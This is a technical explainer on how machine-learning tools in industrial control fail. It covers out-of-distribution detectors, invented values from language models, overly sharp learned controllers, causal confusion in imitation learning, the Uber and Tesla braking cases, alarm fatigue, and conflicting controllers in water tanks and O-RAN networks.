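Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, measured separately how well models detect their own errors and how well they detect unfamiliar input. They trained nine kinds of model on video and sound of people, animals and cartoon characters, then used kitchen recordings as the unfamiliar input. They measured both abilities by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad case is scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.79 and 0.83 at detecting their own errors, but only between 0.55 and 0.62 at detecting the kitchen recordings. The method that ranked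 last on errors came second on unfamiliar input. The study reports the same trends for motor faults. A buyer therefore has little reason to expect that a model that detects its own errors well will also detect unfamiliar input well.

In the motor data, models were also much less accurate under operating conditions they had not been trained on. Dong and colleagues used vibration and sound recordings made under four operating conditions. A model trained in the standard way on three of them averaged 69.9% accuracy on the fourth, compared with 99.9% for a model trained on the fourth. The best specialised method reached 78.2%. When models were trained on only one condition, accuracy in the hardest case fell to between 2% and 18%.

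A detector that looks only for departures from normal can fail in the opposite way, by noticing that conditions are new but wrongly reporting them as a fault. *Robust Fault Detection in Mechanical Multimodal Time Series via Self-Supervised Cross-Modal Reconstruction* (2026) tested such a detector on machinery running at three loads. Accuracy at the middle load was 98.9% when training covered all three loads, but 83.3% when the two higher loads appeared only in the test. Recall barely changed, at 99.5%. If faults are the positive class, as is usual, these figures imply that the detector flagged almost nine in ten healthy samples at the middle load when that load was unfamiliar, compared with roughly a quarter when training had included it.

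### Adding a "none of these" class

The most direct remedy is to add a "none of these" class to the classifier. Engineers collect examples that belong to none of the existing classes, such as readings from disconnected sensors, and train the network to give them that label. At run time the network computes one more score, which adds negligible computation.

An ordinary extra class is not guaranteed to have the highest score far from the data, because its score also changes linearly with distance and another class's score may grow faster. Rashid and colleagues instead scored the extra class with a positively weighted sum of the squares of the network's internal features. When the features grow in proportion to distance, the ordinary scores do too, while the new score grows with the square of the distance and eventually exceeds them. The researchers proved that this happens in almost every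 direction for a ReLU network.

The proof does not fix where the overtaking happens. In the two-class example, let the "none" score be 0.05t² − 3:

| Distance t | Leading class, no "none" class | Leading class, with "none" class | "None of these" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73% | 72% | 2% |
| 10 | 99.3% | 94.6% | 4.7% |
| 20 | 99.995% | 0.1% | 99.9% |

At a distance of 10, the classifier is still badly overconfident, and readings from a sensor with a bounded range may never go far enough for the guarantee to matter. At shorter distances, performance depends on whether the examples used to train the extra class resemble the strange inputs the classifier later receives. A plant can more easily supply examples of a known fault, such as a loose cable, than of one nobody has seen.

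A system also needs a defined action for when it labels something "unknown". In 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Arizona. According to the National Academies, its perception system switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, which delayed braking.

### Ensembles

An ensemble is a set of models trained on the same task with different random samples of the data or different starting values. Engineers run all the models on each input and measure how much their answers differ. The models should agree where the training data constrained their answers and disagree elsewhere, so disagreement suggests that the input is unfamiliar.

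This assumes that the models behave differently where they have no training data. Models trained on the same records can fail on the same inputs, as the false alarms from nuclear-plant data in the previous section showed. If five ReLU classifiers each give the same class 99.99% confidence on an input far from the data, their average is also 99.99%. Running five models also takes five times the computing. The tank's 10-second loop leaves ample time to run five small networks, but a protective relay may not allow enough.

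### Distance from known conditions

Distance-based detectors ignore the class probabilities and measure how far an input lies from the training data. The most common measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how much each quantity normally varies and how the quantities move together. For two quantities x and y, each measured in standard deviations from its average and with correlation ρ:

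distance² = (x² − 2ρxy + y²) ÷ (1 − ρ²)

Suppose the pump's flow and the rise in level have a correlation of 0.9. When both are two standard deviations above average, the distance is 2.1, which is unremarkable. If the flow is that high but the level sensor is stuck, the recorded rise is zero, which is its average value, and the distance is 4.6. The detector can catch the stuck sensor because it checks the level against the pump's flow. It would miss the fault if the pump were running at its average flow.

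The calculation takes little time, but it assumes that normal data form a single, roughly elliptical cloud. Many plants run in several modes, each with its own cloud, and the empty space between two clouds can be closer to the overall average than either cloud is.

Li, Atoui and Li (2025), in *Open-Set Fault Diagnosis in Multimode Processes via Fine-Grained Deep Feature Representation*, addressed this by giving each known condition a separate cloud for each mode. Their method measures the distance from an input to the nearest cloud of the class the network has chosen, compares it with the largest distances seen in training, and rejects the input as an unknown fault if it lies too far out. They tested the method on two simulated chemical processes and a real heating and cooling rig, where the faults were a blocked pump and a blocked pipe. Each test included a fault that was absent from training.

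| Test | Accuracy with a softmax threshold | Accuracy with distances by mode |
|---|---|---|
| Tennessee Eastman simulation | 82.9% | 98.0% |
| Simulated stirred tank reactor | 57.7% | 98.2% |
| Real rig | 22.8% | 99.7% |

On the Tennessee Eastman simulation, the softmax threshold and five other established methods each accepted, on average, more than half of the unknown faults as known conditions. The new method accepted 1.3%. On the real rig, another established method scored 99.5%, so the result there does not set the new method apart. The new method also requires the number of operating modes as an input, and the training data covered every mode in the test. A plant that enters a new mode would be a harder test.

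Li and colleagues report that their method wrongly rejected 1.1% of familiar inputs on the Tennessee Eastman simulation. At that rate, the tank's 8,640 daily decisions would include about 97 unnecessary rejections, so the base-rate arithmetic for fault alarms applies to these warnings too.

### Conformal prediction

Where other detectors leave the threshold to judgement, conformal prediction derives it from a guarantee. Engineers set aside n records of normal operation and compute a measure of strangeness for each, such as the model's prediction error. For an accepted false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the error at the following place when the errors run from smallest to largest:

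place = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

With 999 records and a rate of 0.1%, the threshold is the 999th smallest error, which is the largest in the set. If a new record comes from the same conditions, each of the 1,000 errors is equally likely to be the largest, so the chance that the new one exceeds all the others is at most 1 in 1,000. This holds even if the errors don't follow a bell curve or the model is poor, although a poor model gives a high threshold.

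The same method can make a classifier return a set of classes instead of one. The set includes every class that is not too implausible and is guaranteed to contain the true class in, say, 99% of cases. An answer of "worn pump or blocked inlet" shows an operator more accurately what the data support than a single class at 60%. The guarantee fails if the true cause is not one of the classifier's classes.

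The guarantee also depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the records could have come in any order. Tank readings violate this assumption because the sensor delivers 999 readings in under three hours, and readings from three quiet hours at night are a poor guide to the morning rush. The guaranteed rate is also an average, so a rare operating mode can have a far higher rate of false alarms than the rest. Finally, the guarantee limits only false alarms, not missed faults. A stuck sensor on a quiet night produces errors too small to trigger the detector.

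A test on rocket-engine data showed one of these limits. *Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system* (2025) applied a conformal threshold to short windows of sensor data to catch unknown faults, drifting or saturated sensors and heavy noise. The researchers found that judging a whole recording by comparing its number of flagged windows with a simple threshold could produce too many false positives, because a low false-positive rate for one window does not carry over to a long series of them.

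Conformal prediction adds only a comparison to each decision. Its main drawback is that it needs extra data, because the records set aside for it cannot also train the model, and engineers need new ones whenever they replace the pump or the sensor.

### Results inside a control loop

Most tests of these detectors use recorded data. In a control loop, a tool's commands affect its next inputs, so a fault can move those inputs steadily further from familiar ones. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors on a controller that had learned to land a simulated spacecraft. Each of nine faults was introduced a third of the way through a flight, leaving 334 time steps for a detector to respond. The table gives results for the detector with the highest AUROC on each fault. The false-positive column shows the share of normal steps that the detector would flag if set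 to catch 95% of abnormal ones. The delay is measured using the detector's own alarm threshold, and a delay of 334 means that it never raised an alarm.

| Fault | AUROC | False positives at 95% detection | Average delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy sensors | 0.999 | 0% | 0.1 |
| Sensors dropping to zero | 0.998 | 0% | 0.9 |
| Readings shuffled in time | 0.999 | 0% | 0 |
| Sudden shift in readings | 0.997 | 1% | 0 |
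| Stronger response to all commands | 0.927 | 17% | 297 |
| Stuck actuator | 0.919 | 51% | 45 |
| Response growing gradually | 0.869 | 49% | 326 |
| Delayed readings | 0.697 | 85% | 323 |
| Stronger response to one command | 0.636 | 88% | 334 |

The detectors quickly found faults that make readings look odd. Faults that leave each reading plausible were much harder to detect. Delayed readings, for example, are real readings from a few steps earlier, much like the replayed data that none of Blakely's detectors caught.

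Averaged over the nine faults, Mahalanobis distance scored 0.649 and disagreement within an ensemble scored 0.720. The best average, 0.874, came from a detector that predicts the spacecraft's next state from its current state and the command, and measures the error. This agrees with the tank example, where a detector can spot the stuck sensor only if it also has data on what the pump is doing. But the best-scoring detector was the slowest to raise an alarm, taking 272 steps on average, because its threshold was the highest score seen in normal flights. A simpler detector, based on statistics over a moving window, averaged 0.839 and took 49 steps. The designer of a monitor that uses such a signal to withdraw control would have to weigh better ranking against a later alarm.

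Mittag and colleagues present these figures as a demonstration of their test framework, using one simulator, one controller and 20 flights per fault. For the sensor faults, they altered the recordings after the flight, so the controller never acted on the false readings. In a real control loop, the controller would have responded to them, which might have made the faults easier or harder to detect.

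### Invented values from language models

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using softmax to turn its scores for possible next tokens into probabilities. These probabilities compare ways of continuing the text, but they do not measure whether the finished sentence is true, so the sentence can include a number that no instrument measured.

Suppose the tank's operator asks a language model why the level is falling and is told that "the drain valve is releasing 0.03 m³/s". Nobody has measured that flow, because the tank has only a level sensor. The model may have soundly estimated the figure from the pump's command and the falling level, or it may have invented it, and the sentence would read the same either way. The figure would also pass a range check, because the valve can release ten times as much. The National Academies describe the same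 failure in medicine, where models have confidently inserted non-existent information into summaries.

A conventional forecasting model has a record of past errors that engineers can use to calculate an error bar. A language model's free-form answer usually has neither. If the operator asks how certain the model is, an answer of "95%" is just more generated text unless someone has checked how often such claims turn out right. Asking several times and comparing the answers measures only consistency, since a model can repeat the same invented answer. Engineers could build an error record for one question asked in the same words every time, but they could learn little from it about a different question or a new version of the model.

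Researchers have begun to test language models that propose or issue commands. *Large Language Models for Control* (Rasheed, Ravik and San, 2025) compared three arrangements: a model working from the prompt alone, a model with access to past data, and a model with a separate predictor that scored its candidate actions. The study measured how closely each followed its target and how much it used the actuators. The prompt alone gave workable control. Models with past data or a predictor adapted better when the objective changed but could be more sensitive to constraints.

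*Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) used 100 test cases for a production system, each pairing an event with a command. Results differed notably between models, and further training on control examples made the commands more accurate. The models write commands in a fixed format that ordinary software can read, but a command in the right format can still contain an invented value. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025) compared language models with conventional feedback controllers on a temperature-control task with disturbances. It describes real-time plant use as underexplored and its own investigation as preliminary.

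These tests are good evidence that language models can control some systems, but weaker evidence about whether they invent values. A model can track well on average and still occasionally invent a value, and 100 cases are too few to measure how often that happens. Even if a model made no serious error in 100 independent cases, its true error rate could still plausibly be 3%, which on the tank's 10-second loop would mean about 260 bad commands a day. We also can't infer much from temperature control and production lines about a model's advice in a rare grid emergency.

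Some researchers are therefore testing the proposed action instead of the model's confidence in it. *From Detection to Action* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which language-model agents controlled the temperature in an industrial system and the researchers checked each decision against the system's expected behaviour. *ADMITBench* (2026) offers a common format for recording and judging the actions language models recommend to plant operators. It covers two example profiles so far, and comparisons across independently developed plants and vendors are still to come.

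Invented readings are easier to catch than bad recommendations. Ordinary software can copy each measured value from the plant's records into the reply, with its time and sensor name, and mark any other number as an estimate. The operator would then see that no instrument had measured the drain flow. A proposed setting can't be compared with a record, so engineers can only check it against the physics of the tank and the limits of the equipment.

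## What a wrong output does once it moves equipment

The harm a small reading error does once it reaches the equipment can depend on the controller. On the water tank, the conventional controller turns a slightly wrong level reading into a slightly wrong pump flow, then corrects it at the next reading. With a different controller, the same error can switch the pump repeatedly between off and full power.

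### Small errors and large commands

What separates the two cases is the gain, the amount by which the command changes for a given change in the reading. The tank's conventional controller has a gain of 0.1 m³/s per metre. If the sensor once reads 1 cm too low, the pump delivers an extra 0.001 m³/s, which raises the level by 1 mm before the next decision. As long as the pump stays within its limits, the gap between level and setpoint changes like this:

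next gap = gap × (1 − gain × time between decisions ÷ floor area)

With a decision every 10 seconds and a tank floor of 10 m², a gain of 1 closes the gap between the level and its target in one decision. A gain of 4 multiplies the gap by −3 each time, so the level overshoots and ends up three times as far from the target on the other side.

Suppose a learned tool with a gain of 4 runs the pump, and the level is exactly at the setpoint. One reading that is 1 cm too low produces a command of 0.24 m³/s, and the next three commands are 0.04, 0.5 and 0. The pump never settles, even if every later reading is perfect. Engineers call this rapid switching chatter. The level stays within 22 cm of the setpoint, so an operator who watches only the level would notice little while the pump wears out.

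A neural network's gain varies with its input. It may respond gently at a level of 5 m and very sharply at 4.3 m. Researchers therefore describe it by its Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of a change in output to the change in input that caused it.

Controllers that learn by trial and error easily acquire sharp responses, because a reward for staying on target gives them no reason to move gently. Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, saw this even on a noiseless problem simpler than the tank, where the ideal command was equal to the gap. Standard training methods produced something close to an on-off switch, which reached the target quickly and then oscillated around it. The researchers' remedy, called CAPS, subtracts two penalties during training:

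training objective = task performance − a × (difference between successive commands) − b × (difference between commands for similar inputs)

The constants a and b set the strength of the smoothing. The first penalty discourages jumps over time. The second discourages a high gain by comparing the command for a recorded input with the command for the same input plus a little random noise.

Mysore and colleagues tested the method on a real quadrotor drone. They compared it with a conventional feedback controller and with the best available version of Neuroflight, an earlier learned controller whose rapid commands could overheat the motors. In the table, higher roughness means more high-frequency movement in the motor commands.

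| Controller | Tracking error (degrees per second) | Average current (amperes) | Roughness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 5.01 | 8.07 | 0.4 |
| Neuroflight | 5.19 | 22.87 | 4.3 |
| CAPS, successive commands only | 7.82 | 7.59 | 1.10 |
| CAPS, similar inputs only | 14.85 | 4.59 | 0.37 |
| CAPS, both penalties | 9.28 | 4.86 | 0.16 |

The full method used 79% less current than Neuroflight, but its tracking error was 79% higher, a level the researchers considered acceptable for flight. The conventional controller had the lowest tracking error and used about a third of Neuroflight's current, so the case for a learned controller on this task is not obvious. Simulation also predicted smoothness on the real drone poorly. The version that penalised only successive commands had a roughness of 0.056 in simulation, about a twentieth of its roughness in flight.

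Smoothing a network's commands with a filter, instead of changing the network itself, can make control worse. When Mysore and colleagues tried this on their simple problem, some filters caused slight overshoot and oscillation, and one caused a complete loss of control. The network had been trained without a filter, and adding one changes how the process responds to its commands. Capping how fast a command may change also alters the response that the network was trained on.

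Later researchers have tried to smooth learned controllers without making them sluggish. CAPS adds random noise to an input, which can create a situation that the real process never produces. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (Kwak and Hwang, 2026) instead treats two states as similar if both could have followed from the same previous state. In six simulated tasks, this method reduced roughness by an average of 43.3% compared with a standard training algorithm. On a simulated robot arm, it also reduced the average positioning error from 0.90 to 0.62 cm, so smoothing does not always reduce accuracy. A simulated hopping robot scored about 7% lower, which Kwak and Hwang attribute to too much smoothing when the robot needs to change its actions quickly.

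Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026) found in *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* that an earlier smoothing method, L2C2, had barely smoothed anything. One reason was that it averaged its penalty over all training examples, so the few very sharp responses that jerk the actuator hardly affected the average. The revised method gives more weight to the worst cases. On a real four-legged robot, it made the joints move more smoothly and with less energy, and the tracking error did not differ significantly from that of the unsmoothed controller. When the researchers removed the pauses between commands and doubled the sideways speed, the robot fell over with the unsmoothed controller and kept its balance with the smoothed one. This last result comes from a video demonstration, so it does not show how often the robot would fall with either controller.

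All of these controllers were learned, and these methods all penalise sharp responses to inputs that occur in training. None of the methods guarantees a maximum gain for an input far from the training data. Some network designs limit the gain directly, but Kwak and Hwang note that these designs need extra computing at every decision and that their performance varies widely between tasks.

### Errors that seem to confirm themselves

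Smoothing deals with errors that enter the loop from outside. The loop can also feed a tool's own error back to it, because every command changes the readings that follow.

Suppose a learned tool estimates the town's demand from the pump's latest flow, because the two matched closely in old records, and then sets the pump to that estimate plus a 10% margin. When the flow rises from 0.2 to 0.22 m³/s, the tool's demand estimate rises with it, and the tool commands 0.242 m³/s. Its tenth command is for full power, and a half-full tank overflows about 217 seconds after the first command, although the town's demand has not changed. The estimates stay within about 10% of the pump's flow throughout, because the tool sets that flow, so comparing the two would not reveal the error. The level sensor would reveal it, but this tool does not use that sensor.

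The pattern in the old records was real, but the tool reversed cause and effect. Demand had lowered the level, and a controller had responded by running the pump. The tool's mistake was harmless until it controlled the pump. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) examines this kind of mistake in tools that learn to reproduce an expert's recorded actions. Its example is a driving model whose camera view includes a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The light predicts braking almost perfectly in the recordings, so the model learns to brake when the light is on. When the model drives the car, the light stays off because the model hasn't braked, and the model doesn't brake because the light is off.

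An expert's previous action can mislead a model in the same way. Suppose the tank's operator sets the pump by hand and changes its flow ten times a day. A model that repeats the previous command would match the operator in 8,630 of 8,640 decisions, or 99.9%. But if it controlled the pump, it would never change the flow, so the tank would overflow if the model took over with the pump at full power.

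To test the effect, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the inputs of policies that imitated an expert on simulated control tasks and video games. Every policy predicted the expert's held-out actions almost perfectly. Yet the policies with the extra input either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others or never matched them. In Pong, the policy with the extra input played worse even though it predicted the expert's moves more accurately.

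They also cite an earlier experiment in which other researchers trained driving models in a realistic video game, with and without the car's past positions. A lower prediction score is better.

| Measure | With past positions | Without past positions |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction score on held-out recordings | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

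Collision counts varied so much between runs that the difference in collisions alone would be weak evidence. But all three measures of driving agree, and they contradict the prediction score. The earlier researchers did not attribute the result to causal confusion. De Haan and colleagues proposed that explanation, and it fits their own experiments.

One solution is to train a single network with its inputs randomly hidden, which yields a policy for every combination of inputs. The next step is either to let candidate policies act and keep those that perform best, or to ask an expert about the situations where the candidates disagree most. On a real plant, the first option means letting wrong policies move equipment, so engineers would need a good simulator.

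Later work tries to avoid such trials. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) focuses on the previous action as the misleading input and needs only recordings for training. *GABRIL* (2025) steers a model towards the inputs that mattered to human demonstrators, using records of where they looked. The problem also arises when the inputs include no history. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot that locates a cup by looking for the bowl that always stood beside it in training.

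A high score on held-out recordings gives a buyer little evidence of how well an imitating tool will control equipment. A test has to let the tool's commands affect its next inputs, first in a simulator.

### Braking on a clear road

A false alarm on a screen takes up an operator's attention. If the same detection triggers a protective action, it also moves equipment. On the tank, a false high-level reading that cuts the pump's power could leave the town without water.

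Drivers know this problem as "phantom braking". In February 2022, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation into Tesla cars that slowed sharply with nothing ahead of them. The investigation initially covered 416,000 cars, all from model years 2021 and 2022 (NHTSA, 2022), but the final figure was 695,000.

NHTSA (2026) closed the case on 29 June 2026. It had counted 1,182 reports made to the agency and 25,731 held by Tesla, for a total of 25,900 after removing duplicates, and had identified no crashes or injuries. Typically, a car at highway speed braked and lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. Most drivers pressed the accelerator to override the braking.

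NHTSA reasoned that the cars stayed in their lanes and the gap to the vehicle behind did not shrink enough to cause a collision. The arithmetic supports this for an attentive driver who keeps a normal distance. If a car loses 15 mph evenly over two seconds and the driver behind does not react in that time, the gap shrinks by about 7 m. At 70 mph, a two-second gap is about 63 m. A driver following much more closely would have had little margin.

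The agency closed the case because of the "low demonstrated hazard" and the decline in reports, from 45 in 2024 to 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. It said that closing the case did not rule out a defect. Tesla had released software updates aimed at the problem in early 2022, but the counts don't measure how much those updates helped, because the number of reports also depends on how willing drivers were to complain. Complaints rose around a recall, the opening of the investigation and press coverage. The counts also don't give a false-alarm rate, which would require the distance driven with the system on. The starting count is uncertain too, since the opening document lists 354 complaints and the closing one gives 314 for the same date.

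These complaints concerned adaptive cruise control and Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving systems. NHTSA distinguishes these systems from automatic emergency braking, which runs even when they are off and sounds a warning when it intervenes. The agency found that some of the behaviour coincided with Tesla's mid-2021 switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Camera-based detection usually involves machine learning, so machine learning may have caused some of the false detections, but NHTSA does not identify the component responsible.

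### A delay that suppressed false alarms

Designers can reduce false braking by making a system wait before it acts, but this also delays its response to real emergencies. Uber had built such a delay into the test car from the previous section, which killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. The pedestrian was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from any crosswalk. The report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's records.

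| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
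| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors detected the pedestrian in time, but the software discarded an object's recorded movement whenever it reclassified the object. After each change, it had to predict her path again, often as if she were standing still. It never classified her as a pedestrian because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. As a result, the car did not identify an emergency until 4.4 seconds after first detecting her.

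Uber's software then suppressed braking for one second. The delay was meant to give the software time to check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator time to take over, but the software did not alert her when the delay began. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because false alarms could cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. After that second, the software would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

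When the delay began, the car was travelling at 43 mph and had about 22 m to go. By a rough calculation, constant braking at 7 m/s², the most the software allowed, would have cut the speed at impact to about 18 mph. But Uber also limited how fast braking could build up, to 5 m/s² per second. Under that limit, immediate braking would have cut the speed only to roughly 30 to 35 mph. The limit on build-up therefore mattered almost as much as the delay, and the unstable classifications had already used up far more time than either.

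Two other safeguards could have helped. Video showed the operator looking down from about six seconds before impact until one second before, while her phone was streaming a television show. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or lessen the impact. The car, a Volvo, had its own collision warning and emergency braking, which were inactive whenever Uber's system was driving. The companies considered the two systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. Volvo also had not designed the brake module to prioritize one command if both systems tried to brake.

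Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its braking system prevented the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. Even so, the NTSB found that switching off Volvo's systems without fully replacing them had removed a layer of protection. Uber has since made Volvo's systems available during automated driving. It also changed its software to keep an object's movement history and to brake hard even when a collision is unavoidable.

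The classifier combined laser, radar and camera data. Such classifiers are usually learned, though the NTSB describes this one's sensors and outputs but not how Uber built it. Much of the failure came from ordinary automation rules, written by engineers, that discarded the movement history, suppressed braking for a second and ruled out hard braking in an unavoidable crash.

### Operators who stop responding

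In Tempe, the operator was monitoring a system that seldom needed her to intervene. Operators can also stop responding when a system alerts them too often, a problem known as alarm fatigue. Much of the measured evidence comes from intensive care, where many alarms come from devices that use no machine learning and only compare a reading with a fixed limit.

*Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* cites a figure of about 820 alarms per patient per day, or one every 105 seconds. More than 80% of alarms require no action, but they are not necessarily false. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* quotes a rate of about 40 alarms per patient per hour, of which 70.8% were valid and only 15.3% false. For example, a monitor may correctly report a drop in oxygen that resolves within seconds. *Types and Frequency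 of Infusion Pump Alarms* traces some needless alarms to limits that staff have set too narrowly. A learned detector with no false alarms could therefore exhaust its operators by reporting real but unimportant events.

A higher share of non-actionable alarms seems to increase nurses' fatigue. In the survey *AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units*, the average fatigue score was 27.60 where fewer than 30% of alarms were non-actionable and 35.36 where more than 70% were. Because the survey took place at a single point in time, it cannot show which causes which, and tired nurses may also judge more alarms to be non-actionable.

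*Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* measured how often nurses responded effectively to alarms, which meant checking the alarm, interpreting the patient's signs, and then dealing with the cause or informing a doctor. At first, nurses did this for 38.9% of alarms. They responded late to the rest, or silenced, ignored or switched them off without investigating. After a manual on managing alarms was introduced, the effective share rose to 46.93%, still less than half.

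If the tank's operator responded to alarms like those nurses before the manual, and no more reliably to real alarms than to false ones, a detector with 99% sensitivity would lead to effective action for only 39% of pump faults. Raising its sensitivity to 100% would add less than half a percentage point. The operator might do much better, because the tank's 8.64 false alarms a day are far fewer than a nurse hears. But if each one takes ten minutes to check, checking them all takes nearly an hour and a half a day. A plant can measure its response rate by recording whether operators look for the cause of an alarm before they silence it, and how long they take.

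## How conflicting commands arise and how they are resolved

Two tools can work against each other even when each does its own job correctly. At the tank, the filling tool runs the pump hard while electricity is cheap, and the flow tool opens the drain when the level rises. Together they waste money by pumping water in and then draining it.

Telephone engineers encountered this problem decades ago and called it feature interaction. Call waiting lets a second caller ring a busy line, while call forwarding on busy sends that caller to another number. Each feature works when tested alone, but both respond to the same event, so a subscriber who has both can get only one of them.

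### Kinds of conflict

Most recent research on conflicting commands concerns mobile networks. In an open radio access network (O-RAN), an operator can buy control programs from different suppliers and run them side by side on the same base stations. The faster programs, called xApps, work on a cycle of 10 milliseconds to one second, and some use machine learning. They control settings such as transmit power, each user group's share of radio capacity, and when a phone switches to another cell.

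The O-RAN Alliance, the industry body that writes the Open RAN specifications, distinguishes three kinds of conflict. In a direct conflict, two programs set the same parameter. In an indirect conflict, they set different parameters that affect the same measured quantity. An implicit conflict arises through a link that nobody has modelled. The network examples in the table come from *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2026).

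| Kind | Mobile network | Water tank |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Two programs set the transmit power of one cell | Two tools set the pump's flow |
| Indirect | One program tilts an antenna and so drops calls that another program is meant to keep | One tool sets the pump and another the drain, and both change the level |
| Implicit | One program moves phones to neighbouring cells while another lowers those cells' power | Water from the drain stirs up silt, which blocks the pump's inlet |

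Wadud and his co-authors find the official distinction between indirect and implicit conflicts hard to understand, and other researchers define it differently. *Towards xApp Conflict Evaluation with Explainable Machine Learning and Causal Inference* (Sharma, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines a conflict as implicit if one program's parameter changes another program's parameter. *PACIFISTA* (Brach del Prever, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024) defines it as implicit if no one can observe the dependency, so a conflict stops being implicit once an engineer has measured it. Counts of "implicit conflicts" from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

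Two other problems can occur with any of these kinds of conflict. A stale command was right when a tool issued it but takes effect after conditions have changed. Suppose the filling tool orders full power when the level is 4 m, and a network fault delays the command until the tank has filled to 9 m. Unless a newer command replaces it, the tank overflows 33 seconds after the command arrives. A person and a machine can also give opposing commands. For example, an operator switches the pump off to clear its inlet, and within 10 seconds the tool switches it back on because the level is falling.

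### Two tools that set one pump

Suppose the owner lets the flow tool set the pump as well as the drain. The filling tool writes 0.5 m³/s every 10 seconds. Five seconds after each command, the flow tool writes 0.2 m³/s, which matches the town's draw. The pump follows the latest command, so its flow changes every five seconds, or 17,280 times a day.

The pump delivers an average of 0.35 m³/s. With the drain shut, a half-full tank would overflow in about 333 seconds. If the flow tool opens the drain to 0.15 m³/s, inflow and outflow balance, and the conflict can continue all day. The level then moves up and down by 7.5 cm. The controller reads the sensor every 10 seconds, always at the same point in the cycle, so it records a constant level while the pump wears out.

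The average flow also depends on when the two tools happen to write their commands, so it is not a value anyone chose. If the flow tool writes one second after the filling tool instead of five, its command is in force for nine seconds in every ten, and the average flow drops to 0.23 m³/s.

### Two controllers with different targets

An indirect conflict can be harder to spot, because each actuator receives a consistent series of commands. The worst cases involve integral action, a standard feature of industrial controllers. The tank's one-line rule changes the pump's flow only in proportion to the gap between level and setpoint. If a leak drains 0.05 m³/s, the rule can replace that water only while a gap remains, so the level settles half a metre below the setpoint. Integral action removes this error by adding up the gap over time and strengthening the command until the gap closes.

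Now suppose one such controller runs the pump with a setpoint of 7 m, and another runs the drain with a setpoint of 6 m:

pump flow = 0.2 + 0.1 × (7 − level) + pump total

drain flow = 0.1 × (level − 6) + drain total

Both totals start at zero. At each decision, the pump total grows by 0.001 m³/s for every metre the level is below 7 m, and the drain total by the same amount for every metre it is above 6 m. No level can close both gaps. If the level starts at 6.5 m, both totals grow at the same rate:

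| Time | Pump flow (m³/s) | Drain flow (m³/s) | Level (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.25 | 0.05 | 6.5 |
| 40 minutes | 0.37 | 0.17 | 6.5 |
| 83 minutes | 0.50 | 0.30 | 6.5 |

Both actuators have now reached their limits. The pump lifts two and a half times as much water as the town uses, and 60% of it leaves through the drain. The water level has not changed and looks normal.

The tank's controllers can also no longer respond in time to a change in demand. Their totals keep growing after the actuators reach their limits, and a day later the pump's controller computes a flow of about 4.8 m³/s. If the town's draw then halves, the level rises at 0.01 m/s and the tank overflows in 350 seconds. The pump would not start to slow down until the computed flow had fallen by more than 4 m³/s. Engineers call this integral windup and usually prevent it by freezing the total when the actuator reaches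 its limit. That would prevent the overflow but would not stop the waste. To find the conflict, someone has to compare the two commands and ask why the drain is open while the pump runs at full power.

### Measurements from mobile networks

*PACIFISTA* measured the effects of such conflicts on Colosseum, a large emulator that connects real software radios through simulated radio conditions. The test network had one base station, six user devices and 50 blocks of radio capacity to share out. One program was designed to maximise throughput and another to save energy. The throughput program alone achieved a median of about 4 Mbit/s. When both ran together, neither met its goal, because throughput fell by about half and the network used more capacity than it did under the energy-saving program alone.

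That example is the most striking in the paper, whose overall summary gives a loss of up to 30% for programs with opposed goals and 16% for a case with similar goals. The two programs in the example weren't learned tools, since they drew their commands at random around fixed averages. The study also profiled three programs trained by reinforcement learning, which shared one goal and showed little conflict. This is good evidence that opposed goals cause losses, but weak evidence that learned tools are especially prone to conflict.

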